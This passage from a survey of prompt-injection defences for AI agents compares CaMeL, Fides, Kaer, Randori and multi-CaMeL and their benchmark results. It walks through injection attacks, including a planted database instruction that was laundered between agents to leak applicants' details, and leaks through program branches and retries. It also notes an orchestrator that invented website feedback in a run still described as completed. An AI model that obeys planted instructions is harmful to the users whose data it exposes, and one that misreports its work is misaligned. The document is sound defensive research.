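The laptop program would visit each shop, have a quarantined model return two numbers, divide them and save the table. No page could influence the code, because the planning model would write it before the program opened any pages. The program could open a specifications tab when a page showed no warranty, but only if the planning model had included that step in the code.

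### Context-minimization

The last pattern deals with untrusted text in the user's own request. The user may be hostile or may have unknowingly pasted in an attacker's text. The model turns the request into something narrower, such as a database query, and software deletes the request before the model writes its answer. For example, if a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to give a huge discount, that instruction is no longer in the chatbot's context when it writes the quote.

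But the request still determines the query, and an injection can survive in whatever the model extracts. For example, a medical chatbot might summarise a patient's symptoms before looking up a diagnosis, and the summary could repeat the injection. A stricter version deletes the summary too, but then the chatbot can't adapt its answer to anything the patient said.

Suppose the user of the laptop system pastes in an advertisement that contains an injection. The system could extract the laptop's model name and delete the rest before searching. This would not protect it from injections in the shops' pages, which it reads later.

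### Why a separate browser agent is not enough

Magentic-One separates planning from reading, as a dual-LLM system does, but it doesn't isolate the planner from untrusted text. Its WebSurfer agent reads web pages and reports in free text, and the orchestrator reads that report before choosing the next agent and writing its instructions. This breaks Willison's rule that unfiltered output from the quarantined model must never reach the planning model. WebSurfer isn't quarantined either, because it can click and type.

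To turn Magentic-One into a dual-LLM system, a developer would have to stop broadcasting WebSurfer's replies and screenshots. Software would store each reply and give the orchestrator only a variable name or a value in a restricted form.

One experiment seems to suggest that separating agents is nearly enough to stop prompt injection. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) tested 649 attacks that had all succeeded against a single agent running gpt-5-mini. Dividing the work between agents with different tools reduced the success rate to 0.31%, or two attacks. Putting the content into JSON without separating the agents reduced it to 14.18%. With both measures, no attack succeeded.

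However, these attacks were selected for working on one agent, which did not favour text that would survive being passed to another. Triedman and colleagues designed their false status reports to survive being passed between agents, and those attacks often succeeded against Magentic-One.

### What a narrow output can carry

Willison allowed one exception to his rule. The quarantined model may choose from a fixed set of categories, and the planning model may see the choice once software has checked that it is in the set. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) develops this exception into a general method. Its quarantined model can return whole numbers, decimals, yes/no answers and choices from a list that the developer has vetted. Like the numeric replies suggested earlier for WebSurfer, these formats cannot carry an instruction.

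The difference from free text can be measured in bits. A choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so a yes/no answer carries at most one. In the shopping agent, the quarantined model scores each review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and again on relevance. That allows 121 combinations, or just under 7 bits. A 30-character name made of lower-case letters and underscores can carry about 143 bits, enough for a short command.

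Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest limiting the names a coding agent takes from untrusted documentation to 30 characters, and think an injection is unlikely to survive strict enough formatting. Willison is less sure, because a name of that length can spell out a dangerous command. Long lists of numbers can also encode text, so Jacob and colleagues limit their length. Limiting the size of each number makes sense for the same reason.

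They tested the method on three agents, using GPT-4o for shopping and scheduling and GPT-5.2 for fixing bugs.

| Agent | What the planning model receives | Utility without and with the defence | Attack success without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Two scores for each review | 21.8%, 22.4% | 31.7%, 0% |
| Scheduling meetings | A list of time slots from the other person's emails | 90.0%, 91.0% | 63.0%, 0% |
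| Fixing software bugs | The type of bug, with file and line numbers | 68.3%, 45.0% | 98.9%, 0% |

The defence did not measurably reduce the agents' success rate when they needed only a few numbers or time slots. Bug reports explain problems in ordinary language, and without that explanation the agent succeeded about a third less often. The experiment used only one fixed injection for each agent, so the zeros in the last column are persuasive mainly because of how the defence is designed.

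The shopping agent's protection also covers only reviews. Its planning model still reads the rest of the product page, including the description, which on many sites comes from the seller. An agent that visits unfamiliar shops would need to restrict that text as well.

A narrow output can still be false, since a dishonest review can get the highest score on both scales. The shopping agent uses the median score, so a single review has little effect, but a seller who buys enough reviews can still shift the median. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent this kind of deception.

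*Twin Agent* (2026) lets an agent that explores untrusted material send short hints, up to a set budget, to the agent that acts. The budget controls the trade-off between security and utility. This design keeps more of the original agent's usefulness than a rigid plan does, but it has no formal guarantee.

### Building fixed plans in open-source frameworks

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) explains how to build plan-then-execute systems in three frameworks. In LangGraph, which represents a workflow as a graph, the software keeps a record of the user's request, the plan and the results of completed steps. A planner writes the plan and names one tool for each step. For each step, the software creates a temporary agent that has only that tool, so an agent doing a calculation can't send an email. After each step, the software moves to the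 next one or stops.

The sample code gives each temporary agent the history of earlier steps. Text from a web page can therefore influence how a later agent uses its one tool, such as what it writes to a file, but it cannot add another step.

In CrewAI, a manager agent plans and delegates the tasks. The developer can list the tools allowed for each task, and this list overrides the agent's usual, longer list. But if the manager reads each worker's results before deciding what to delegate next, it is an ordinary orchestrator again, like the CrewAI orchestrator that Triedman and colleagues hijacked.

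In AutoGen, the developer writes a function that chooses the next agent. The sample function starts with a planner, then calls a coder, then runs the code in a Docker container. If the program fails, the function calls the coder again. The model does not control this order, although it still writes the code.

### How replanning weakens the guarantee

A fixed plan fails when a tool breaks or a page doesn't match the plan, so Del Rosario and colleagues recommend replanning in production systems. After each step, a model receives the user's goal, the original plan and the outcomes of all steps so far. It can then continue, write a new plan or mark the task complete.

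Those outcomes can include text from web pages. Once the replanning model has read them, a page can influence which tools the system calls next, which the fixed plan was meant to prevent. Giving each step only one tool doesn't solve this, because the new plan chooses the tools. The guide promotes both control-flow integrity and replanning without addressing the conflict between them. Its sample LangGraph code avoids the problem because it has no replanning step.

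The guide's other, safer suggestion is for the planner to include fallback branches in the original plan, such as a second tool to try if the first fails. A page could then influence only the choice between existing branches, as in AutoGen's GraphFlow.

*Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) applies narrow outputs to replanning. When an agent fails, it chooses a reason from a fixed list, such as denied access or a missing file. The planning model receives that reason but no text from the agent. It can change the plan only through seven operations, which include repeating a step, giving it to another agent and inserting a new one. Software then rejects any plan that would use capabilities the user hasn't authorised or send results to an agent that isn't allowed to receive them.

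The researchers built 14 tasks that require replanning and made the file-reading agent malicious. The agent's 14 goals included running a planted script and deleting data. The researchers compared Kaer with Magentic-One and with ControlValve, an earlier defence that derives its rules about permitted agents and instructions from the task before work begins. The table gives the results with gpt-5.6-sol, from 70 normal runs and 820 attacks on each system.

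| System | What the planner reads | Utility | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | Every agent's reply | 91.4% | 65.0% |
| ControlValve | Every agent's reply, but its choices must satisfy the rules | 54.3% | 30.2% |
| Kaer with free text | A failed agent's explanation in its own words | 74.3% | 24.3% |
| Kaer | A reason from the fixed list | 64.3% | 7.7% |

The two versions of Kaer differ only in how agents report failures, so the drop in the attack rate from 24.3% to 7.7% is good evidence that free text was a major route for attacks. The effect on utility is less clear, because the fixed list lowered it by ten points here but raised it from 60.0% to 65.7% with gpt-5.6-terra. These attack rates don't predict how often a web page would succeed, because the attacker controlled everything the malicious agent wrote, whereas a page would first have to mislead an honest agent.

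Magentic-One completed far more tasks than Kaer. Kaer mostly failed when the planner needed a fact that the list couldn't express, such as where to find missing data or, in the laptop task, which tab to open.

Most of the attacks that succeeded against Kaer didn't involve replanning. The malicious agent reported success and put its instruction in the result, which the software passed to another agent, such as the coder. When the attacker always used this route, 13.4% of attacks succeeded. Mallick and colleagues then had a model check each result. The model could only accept the result or give a reason from the same list. This check reduced the success rate to 3.2%.

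### Combining the patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend using several patterns together. For the laptop task, a planning model could write the whole program before the system opens any page. A separate quarantined model could then read each shop's site and return only a price and a warranty length in years. A hostile page couldn't add a purchase, rewrite the program or change another shop's figures. However, a customer's complaint on a shop's page could still cause the quarantined model to report a three-year warranty as two years.

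| Pattern | Protection | Remaining risk | Lost flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | No model reads the results of actions, so injections in them have no effect | A hostile request can lead to the wrong choice from the menu | The agent can't use anything it finds |
| Plan-then-execute | Untrusted text can't add or reorder tool calls | It can change the contents of planned calls | The agent can't add a step when something unexpected happens |
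| Map-reduce | One document can't affect how the system reads another | A document can misrepresent itself | The system can't read documents together or report outside its chosen categories |
| Dual LLM | The planning model never reads untrusted text | Variables can hold false or harmful values | The planning model can't base decisions on what a page contains |
| Code-then-execute | Untrusted text can't change the program | It can change the values the program uses | The program handles only situations that the planning model foresaw |
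| Context-minimization | An injection in the user's request can't directly affect the final answer | It can affect the query or summary that the model makes from the request | The answer can't reflect details that the software has deleted |

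## Tracking where data came from inside one agent

A fixed program stops a web page from adding a bank transfer, but the page can still supply a false account number for a transfer the user requested. To catch this, the software has to know where the account number came from, which it can't reliably tell from a shared conversation. CaMeL, the Google DeepMind system that implements the code-then-execute pattern, therefore keeps values in program variables, where ordinary software can label each one with its source. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced the system.

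### How CaMeL carries out a request

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, a paper that extends CaMeL, give a short example. A user wants to tell Bob about a meeting at 3pm, and Bob's email address is somewhere in the messages of a work channel. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

1. The planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a program that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends him the message. The program is in a restricted form of Python, without features such as open-ended loops.
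2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the channel's messages and stores them in a variable, with a label recording their source. The planning model never sees them.
3. The interpreter gives the messages to the quarantined model and asks for Bob's address. The quarantined model has no tools and can only return a value. The interpreter stores the address and keeps track of the messages it came from.
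4. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that a developer has written for the sending tool. The function checks the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call and gives a reason.

In CaMeL, these labels are called capabilities. Each is a record attached to a value, listing the value's sources and the people who may read it. The term had a different meaning in Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, where a capability was a token that let its holder write to a file.

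### A false recipient in an unchanged program

The program alone has the same flaw as Willison's design. An attacker who posts in the channel could get the quarantined model to return his own address instead of Bob's, and the unchanged program would send him the message. If the last step were a payment, he could change the amount in the same way.

A policy can catch this by checking where the address came from. Nikolaou and colleagues give two such rules, one forbidding direct messages to a recipient taken from an untrusted source and the other forbidding payments if either the recipient or the amount came from an untrusted source. The attacker's address came from the channel, so the interpreter would block the message.

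The list of permitted readers protects private data. For example, Peters-Gill and colleagues describe a policy that blocks an email if its contents derive from private data and the recipient has no right to read them.

The rule about recipients also blocks legitimate messages. Bob's real address would have come from the channel too, so the interpreter would refuse the message even if nobody had attacked. The policy can check the address's source but not whether the address is Bob's. To send the message, the program would need either the user's approval or an address from somewhere strangers can't write, such as the user's contacts.

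In the laptop task, CaMeL would label each price and warranty with the shop's page as its source. If the user then ordered a laptop, a policy could require the delivery address to come from the user but accept a price from the shop. The mistaken two-year warranty would still end up in the table, even though its source would be labeled correctly, because the user asked for figures from the shops' pages.

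### CaMeL on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, the test environment described earlier, has 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals, and ordinary code checks which of them the agent achieved.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), a response from a security company, reports that CaMeL originally completed 67% of tasks under a strict policy. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that two injections succeeded in the original evaluation. In one, the user asked the agent to make a payment by following a document that the attacker had tampered with. CaMeL's designers place this case outside their threat model. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo counted this as a successful attack because the quotation contained the text its check looked for.

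Garby and colleagues also reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with and without its policies. Some runs under attack did not finish, so the totals in the table differ.

| | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility without policies | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| Utility with policies | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Successful attacks without policies | 1 of 240 | 4 of 382 |
| Successful attacks with policies | 0 of 231 | 0 of 357 |

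The fixed program provided nearly all of the protection here. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call or file that the program would never have included. The policies stopped the few remaining attacks but reduced the agent's utility by nearly half.

The policies still add protection. AgentDojo mostly tests attacks that make an agent take new actions, which a fixed program prevents. An attacker who knew the agent used CaMeL would do better to falsify the values in actions the user had requested.

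A fixed program can also permit too much. One banking task tells the agent to read a file and follow the file's instructions precisely. In two runs without policies, the planning model responded with a program that had an instruction for each tool. The attacker could then use the file to select the actions they wanted without changing the program.

### Fides, which plans one step at a time

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, a Microsoft system that labels data without fixing the whole plan in advance. Its planning model chooses a tool, gets the result and then chooses again, as an ordinary agent does.

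Software controls what the planning model sees by comparing the label on each part of a result with the label on the conversation so far. If showing that part would make the conversation less trusted or more private, the software stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The planning model might therefore see an email's date but not its body.

When Fides combines two values, the result is untrusted if either value was, and only people who could read both may read it. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of the two.

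One policy that uses these labels allows an action with consequences only if the decision to take it and everything passed to the tool are based on trusted data. A developer can relax this for particular arguments, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but accepting a message that quotes web search results. Another policy lets the agent send data out only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

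Sometimes the planning model needs to know what a variable contains before it can continue. It can ask a quarantined model about the contents and store the answer in another variable, or it can open the variable itself. Opening it exposes the planning model to untrusted text, so the software marks the whole conversation as untrusted, and the policies may block later actions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) contrasts this choice with CaMeL, in which the plan cannot depend on what the tools return.

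Costa and colleagues also propose a compromise, in which the planning model reads only answers too short to carry an instruction. Suppose the user wants a calendar event if any of three emails contains a meeting request. A quarantined model reads the emails and answers yes or no, and the planning model sees only that answer. If it is yes, another query puts the meeting's details into a variable, which the planning model passes to the calendar without reading it. In the laptop task, the planning model could use the same kind of yes-or-no query to check whether the second shop's page showed a warranty, and open the specifications tab if it didn't.

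The next table gives utility on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and no attack. The ordinary agent reads every tool result directly.

| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Fides with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted text recovered much of the utility lost to the policies, except on travel tasks. Many travel tasks allow tool calls after the agent has read untrusted text, so hiding the text only made them harder. A better model helped, and Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1.

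Costa and colleagues counted 152 genuine successful attacks on the ordinary agent and 21 on Fides when both ran without policies. The attacks on Fides could succeed because nothing then stopped its planning model from opening a variable and acting on the contents. With the policies on, no attack succeeded against either agent.

That perfect score depends on well-placed labels. AgentDojo doesn't supply any, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted whenever one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A developer whose agent browses the web has no list of attacks to work from and would have to distrust nearly everything on a page.

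Hiding data can also lead to worse decisions. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to change a password if it finds a suspicious transaction. Fides hid the transaction's subject line, and the planning model decided from the amount alone, without opening the variable. Because the agent had relied only on trusted data, the policy allowed the change. The agent guessed correctly, but without using the subject line, which was the most informative evidence.

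### Leaks through branches and retries

Garby and colleagues found two ways for private information to get past CaMeL's labels. One uses the branches of a program. Suppose a program has two switches, A and B, which both start on and carry no private label. If the user's bank balance is above a threshold, the program turns A off. If A is still on, the program turns B off. Finally, the program emails an outsider if B is on.

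If the balance is low, A stays on, so the program turns B off and sends no email. If the balance is high, the program turns A off and skips the instruction that turns B off, so it sends the email. The outsider learns whether the balance is high, yet B never gets a private label. CaMeL updates a variable's label only when the program changes the variable, and here the information comes from B staying unchanged.

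An attacker would have trouble exploiting this through an injection, because the planning model writes the program before the system reads anything untrusted. But a program could contain such a pattern by accident, so the problem is more serious for anyone who wants a guarantee. Computer scientists have known about the flaw since the 1970s, and the standard remedy is for the interpreter to stop the run whenever a branch that depends on private data would change something public.

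The other leak comes from retries. When a program fails, CaMeL has the planning model write another, and ordinary Python code outside the interpreter manages the attempts without tracking labels. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on private data, so each failure can reveal one bit. Repeated attempts can reveal a whole secret, and fourteen yes-or-no answers are enough to identify a four-digit PIN.

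CaMeL censors the error messages that reach the planning model, which reduces the leak but has no security proof. Garby and colleagues avoid the leak in their own agent, Randori. Its planning model tests and corrects its program on an artificial copy of the tools before the agent accesses any real data. This also prevents a retry from repeating a real action, such as a payment. However, the agent can't repair a program that fails only on the real data.

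Randori runs in LLMbda, a small programming language that the researchers designed so they could prove its label rules correct. They checked the proofs with Lean, a computer proof checker. The main theorem is that no program in the language lets private data influence public results, except by affecting whether a run finishes.

Tallam and Miller point out related leaks that labels on values miss. If a program fetches a page once for each unit of a secret number, the site's owner can learn the number by counting the requests in the server's logs. Running times and errors can also reveal information. Tallam and Miller suggest capping such loops or combining the requests into one.

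### Who writes the policies

Someone has to write a policy for every tool that can do harm. Tallam and Miller warn that a company with hundreds of tools would end up with inconsistent and duplicated rules. They recommend shared rules in a language made for access control, and stricter checks for riskier actions. Reading public data would need only a basic check, moving a file within the user's own folders might need a quick confirmation, and a bank transfer would need full checks and approval. This seems sensible, but they did not test it with CaMeL.

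CaMeL also detects broken rules late, because it runs each policy only when the program reaches that tool. Suppose a security team requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. If the program has no approval step, CaMeL may analyse an alert at length before the policy blocks the disconnection. CaMeLoT avoids this waste by checking the program's possible paths before running it. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT describes that path to the planning model, which revises the program. CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about a whole run, such as closing every incident ticket that the agent opens. It simplifies loops to make the check possible, so it may reject some safe programs. Someone also still has to supply the rules or check those that a model extracts from the user's request.

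Some reasonable requests break any strict rule. If a user asks an agent to find a friend's payment details on the friend's website and send $50, the agent has to take the recipient from a web page. LLMbda handles such cases with an operation called endorsement, which marks a particular untrusted value as trusted. The planning model writes the endorsement into the program before the agent reads any untrusted data, so an injection cannot add one.

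With endorsement and GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of AgentDojo's banking tasks, twice the rate of CaMeL with policies. Removing endorsement lowered utility from 75% to 62.5% with Qwen3.7-plus and from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Both were in the task where the user tells the agent to pay whatever a file says, because once a program endorses the file's contents, anyone who can edit the file controls the payment.

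The planning model may also endorse too many values as trusted, and nothing in LLMbda prevents that. The proof limits the damage by showing that endorsing a value can't make private data public, but a wrongly endorsed value could still cost the user money.

### When labels on data are enough

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) contains proofs about small example agents, three of which show what labels can and can't do. Isabelle/HOL, another proof checker, verified each proof.

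Dongol compares each agent with a reference agent that runs the same program under the same policies but never follows injected instructions. An attacker can tell two possible values of a secret apart if he sends the same content in both cases and receives different messages. The agent is secure if an injection never lets the attacker tell apart two values that he couldn't also tell apart with some input to the reference agent. Disclosures that the user intended therefore don't count as leaks. If an assistant sends the user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting, an attacker who obtains it through an injection learns nothing he couldn't have learned by asking for a meeting.

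In all three examples, the quarantined model receives the user's private notes together with an email from the attacker.

| What the program does | Labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the attacker a reply that the quarantined model wrote | None | Leaks, because an injection can make the reply quote the notes |
| Sends the attacker a reply that the quarantined model wrote | The notes, and anything computed from them, are private | Secure however the quarantined model behaves |
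| Sends the attacker a fixed 1 or a fixed 0, depending on the quarantined model's answer | The notes, and anything computed from them, are private | Leaks, because the choice of number can depend on the notes |

Labels on data are enough if private information can reach the attacker only inside a labelled value, but not if it can also determine which of several public messages the program sends. For example, an injection can make the quarantined model answer 1 only if the notes contain a certain fact. The policy lets the program send either 1 or 0 because both are public, but an attacker who receives a 1 learns that the notes contain that fact.

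The secure program isn't much use, however, because every reply is computed from the notes and the policy therefore blocks honest replies too. The verdict also assumes that the attacker can't see the contents of a blocked message, though he would learn nothing from seeing only which tool the policy blocked.

These labels correspond to CaMeL's normal mode. Its strict mode, which Dongol did not model, also labels values with the conditions that control them. That should catch the choice between 1 and 0, but it may not close every such leak. Garby and colleagues describe CaMeL refusing an email inside a branch that depends on a private balance, so their two-switch example appears to work even when CaMeL tracks conditions.

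Fides allows this kind of leak by design. It guarantees only that private data doesn't flow directly into a public message, so the agent's choice of actions may still reveal something about that data. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing this too would in effect forbid the agent from taking any publicly visible action after reading private data.

A developer can sometimes avoid the problem by keeping private data out of the query. In Dongol's model, the quarantined model's answer can depend on the notes only if the program passes them to it. If the program passed only the email, an injection could still make the answer false, but the answer would contain nothing from the notes. This works for sorting incoming email, but not for writing a reply that needs both the email and the notes.

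Dongol's verdicts cover only leaks, not attacks that make an agent do something harmful without revealing a secret, such as paying a false account. Preventing such a payment still requires a policy on where the account number can come from, or a person who checks the number.

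## Keeping instructions and data apart when one agent calls another

CaMeL protects a single agent by hiding untrusted values from its planning model. In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that a team of such agents is not equally safe, because one agent's untrusted data can become the next agent's instructions. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives the agents separate channels for instructions and data.

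### A tree of agents

The result covers systems in which one agent uses another as a tool. Peters-Gill and colleagues write such a system as *M* = (*A*, *H*, *T*), where *A* is the set of agents, *H* is their hierarchy, and *T* is the set of tools. The hierarchy is a tree with the orchestrator at its root. Every other agent has one parent, and only that parent can call it.

The user talks only to the orchestrator. Each child agent treats its parent as its user and returns its answer to the parent as a tool result, as in Agent Framework.

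A control-flow plan is a program, fixed in advance, that determines which tools a system calls and in what order, given what earlier calls return. The system as a whole has control-flow integrity if it can only follow a plan determined by the user's request and other trusted information. The plan can contain conditions, so a tool's output can select an existing branch but can't add one.

A single CaMeL agent meets this definition because its planning model writes the program before the agent reads anything untrusted. In a tree of agents, each child's planning model writes a program when the parent calls that child, and by then another agent may have read hostile text. These programs together make up the system's plan, so a page that changes one of them changes the plan.

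### How data turns into an instruction

Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated the problem with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent that could send emails and Slack messages. All three ran CaMeL, with GPT-5.2 as both the planning model and the quarantined model. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants' details on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email those details to an outside address. The attack went as follows:

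1. The orchestrator's planning model wrote a program to get the details from the database agent, have the quarantined model summarise them, and ask the notification agent to send the summary to Julie.
2. The database agent's planning model wrote a program that fetched the records. The planted text came back with them, but neither planning model saw it.
3. The orchestrator's quarantined model summarised the records, and the planted instruction survived in some form.
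4. The orchestrator's program inserted the summary into its message to the notification agent.
5. The notification agent's planning model read the whole message as its user's request. It wrote a program that sent the Slack message and also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

The programs of the orchestrator and the database agent were the same with and without the attack. Only the notification agent's program changed.

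Peters-Gill and colleagues call this failure boundary laundering. Triedman and colleagues had already compared hijacking to laundering, but in their attacks the orchestrator's model read a false report and acted on it. Here the orchestrator's planning model never received the hostile text. Ordinary software pasted it into a message, and the notification agent followed it because it trusted everything its parent sent.

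The orchestrator's interpreter could still have traced the summary to the database when it made the call. But the notification agent accepted only plain text, so it did not receive any record of where the summary came from. The researchers had also switched off CaMeL's security policies. A policy that banned tool outputs from messages to other agents would have stopped the attack, but it would also have kept the summary from reaching Julie.

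Permissions can lose their limits in a similar way. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe a user who allows an agent to send one particular summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but then issues a credential that permits sending any mail. The mail service checks the credential properly but cannot tell that the user approved only one recipient and one text.

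Running CaMeL in each agent stops attacks that work only by hijacking the agent that reads the planted text. In the OMNI-LEAK attack, for example, planted text led a database agent to open a private table. When Peters-Gill and colleagues repeated the attack with CaMeL in every agent, all five attempts failed. Five attempts are too few to estimate a success rate, especially since some undefended models had resisted almost every OMNI-LEAK attack. The design is more persuasive evidence than the test, because the database agent's planning model never receives the text that would tell it to open the table.

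### Why the failure is general

Peters-Gill and colleagues then prove that the problem isn't peculiar to these three agents. They make what they call an expressivity assumption, which has two parts:

- For any agent and any of its tools, some request leads the agent to call that tool and return the result.
- For any agent, any two of its tools and any input to the first, some request leads the agent to call the first tool with that input and then call the second with an input that depends on the result. Either tool may be another agent, and both may be the same tool.

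This is a mild assumption, because an agent would be of little use if it couldn't look something up and use the answer in its next step.

The claim is that a multi-agent system lacks control-flow integrity if any of its tools returns untrusted data, even if every agent has control-flow integrity by itself.

The proof starts with an agent that has a tool that returns untrusted data, such as a browser agent. The tree contains at least one other agent, so the browser agent must have a child or a parent.

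Suppose the browser agent has a child agent. By the second part of the assumption, for some request the browser agent reads a page and then sends the child an instruction that depends on that page. The child's planning model writes its program from that instruction, so the program depends on untrusted data.

Suppose the browser agent has a parent. By the first part of the assumption, some request leads the browser agent to read a page and return the result. By the second part, some request leads the parent to make that call and then call the browser agent again with an instruction that depends on the first reply. The browser agent's program for the second call therefore depends on untrusted data.

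This can happen in a system with only a parent and one child. In the laptop task, an orchestrator might ask the browser agent what the second shop's page shows, then tell it to open whichever tab the reply mentions. The page could hijack the browser agent by influencing that reply, which determines the orchestrator's next instruction.

The claim establishes that at least one request leaves the system open to attack. It does not establish how often attacks succeed, since other requests may be safe and a model may ignore the injected text anyway.

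The proof also has a small gap, because an instruction can depend on untrusted data without containing any, as when a parent uses a tool's output to choose between two prewritten requests. Elsewhere in the paper, Peters-Gill and colleagues accept that kind of choice as compatible with control-flow integrity. The proof therefore needs the somewhat stronger assumption that a parent can copy text from a tool into an instruction. Most agents can do this, but the proof wouldn't cover a system whose agents exchanged only numbers and choices from a fixed list.

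### Two channels in multi-CaMeL

Multi-CaMeL changes how a parent calls a child. The table shows the request to message Julie in both forms, simplified.

| Ordinary call | Multi-CaMeL call |
|---|---|
| `notification_agent(message="Send this to Julie on Slack: " + summary)` | `notification_agent(message="Send the summary to Julie on Slack.", variables={"summary": summary})` |
| The child's planning model reads the summary as part of its request | The child's planning model reads only the request, and its program fetches the summary later |

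The child's planning model writes a program that fetches the variable at run time. The program can pass the value to a tool or to the quarantined model, but the value never enters the planning model's context.

Multi-CaMeL tells the parent's planning model to put anything from a tool into a variable. Because a model might not comply, the interpreter enforces two rules:

- The message must not depend on any tool's output.
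- A value keeps its provenance and its list of permitted readers when it moves to another agent.

The rule about messages applies even to tools the developer trusts, so if the orchestrator looks up today's date with a tool, it must pass the date as a variable.

This rule is enough to give the whole system control-flow integrity. The orchestrator's program depends only on trusted information, so the messages it can send to its children do too. Each child therefore writes its program from a trusted message, and the same reasoning applies at every level of the tree. Replacing each call to an agent with that agent's program gives one large plan that a web page can't rewrite, although a page can still influence which of the plan's branches the system takes (branch steering).

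The provenance rule lets a policy apply across agents. In the example with Julie, the notification agent could refuse to email applicants' details to an outsider because the database agent's label would still be attached. Without that label, the notification agent would have no record that the details were private.

Multi-CaMeL also depends more on correct labels than CaMeL does. A single CaMeL agent has control-flow integrity even without labels because its program is fixed, but the interpreter in multi-CaMeL needs labels to keep tool outputs out of messages. Multi-CaMeL inherits the flaw that Garby and colleagues found, in which information can pass through a program's branches without a label. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation could therefore fail to enforce the rule in some cases, even though the protocol is sound.

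One of their published runs shows the two channels in an ordinary task. A user asks which sensors on a chiller, an industrial cooling machine, might help detect an overheating compressor. The orchestrator has one agent list the chiller's sensors, then passes the list as a variable to an agent that matches sensors to faults. The second agent's planning model can't see whether the variable holds a proper list or plain text, so its program handles both. The orchestrator's program also includes a simpler fallback request in case the first one fails. The system finds that 10 of the 12 sensors may be relevant.

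### Attacks on MultiAgentDojo

To measure security, Peters-Gill and colleagues built MultiAgentDojo, the multi-agent version of AgentDojo whose results without defenses appeared earlier. It divides the tools in each of AgentDojo's four environments among two to four agents under an orchestrator. The office environment, for example, has separate agents for email, the calendar and files. Dividing the tools didn't make the tasks noticeably harder. Undefended models completed an average of 71.7%, compared with 71.0% in the original.

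The researchers paired each user task with every attacker goal in the same environment, which gave 949 attacks for each model and configuration. They ran every configuration without security policies.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
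| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The undefended average of 12.9% comes almost entirely from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Flash Lite's low rate probably reflects limited ability more than resistance to injection, since it completed only 27.8% of ordinary tasks.

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that it is immune, because the test used a fixed set of attacks and participants in the public competition broke every model. GPT-5.5 had no failures to prevent, so its results also can't show whether multi-CaMeL makes it safer.

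CaMeL in each agent and multi-CaMeL differ by about nine successful attacks, roughly five on GPT-4.1 and four on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of them involved boundary laundering, as the theory predicts. The small number doesn't mean that the failure would be rare in practice, because nobody wrote these injections to exploit it. An attacker who knew how the agents passed messages could target tasks in which text from a page reaches an agent with useful powers.

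One of the nine began on a web page. A user asked the system to give Dora and Eve feedback on their websites, and both pages contained an instruction to send a link to someone else. The web agent returned the text of the pages, and the orchestrator, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, put that text into its instructions to the Slack agent. The Slack agent's planning model then added the attacker's message to its program.

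In the published multi-CaMeL run of the same task, the protocol blocked a different injection, and Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the task as completed. But the orchestrator's planning model had invented the feedback, writing it into its program before the web agent fetched either page. The message praised Dora's site for its clean design and informative content, although the page contained little more than her email address and a statement that it was her personal site.

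The same run shows why security policies would still matter. The system invited Dora to the Slack workspace using the email address on her page. If an attacker had changed that address, multi-CaMeL without policies would have had no rule against inviting the attacker instead.

### The cost to ordinary work

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured utility on MultiAgentDojo and on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks that includes the chiller question. AssetOpsBench has an orchestrator and four specialised agents, and a language model judges the results. The researchers excluded 29 of its 141 tasks because the required data didn't exist, so the judge would have been grading how well a model explained its failure.

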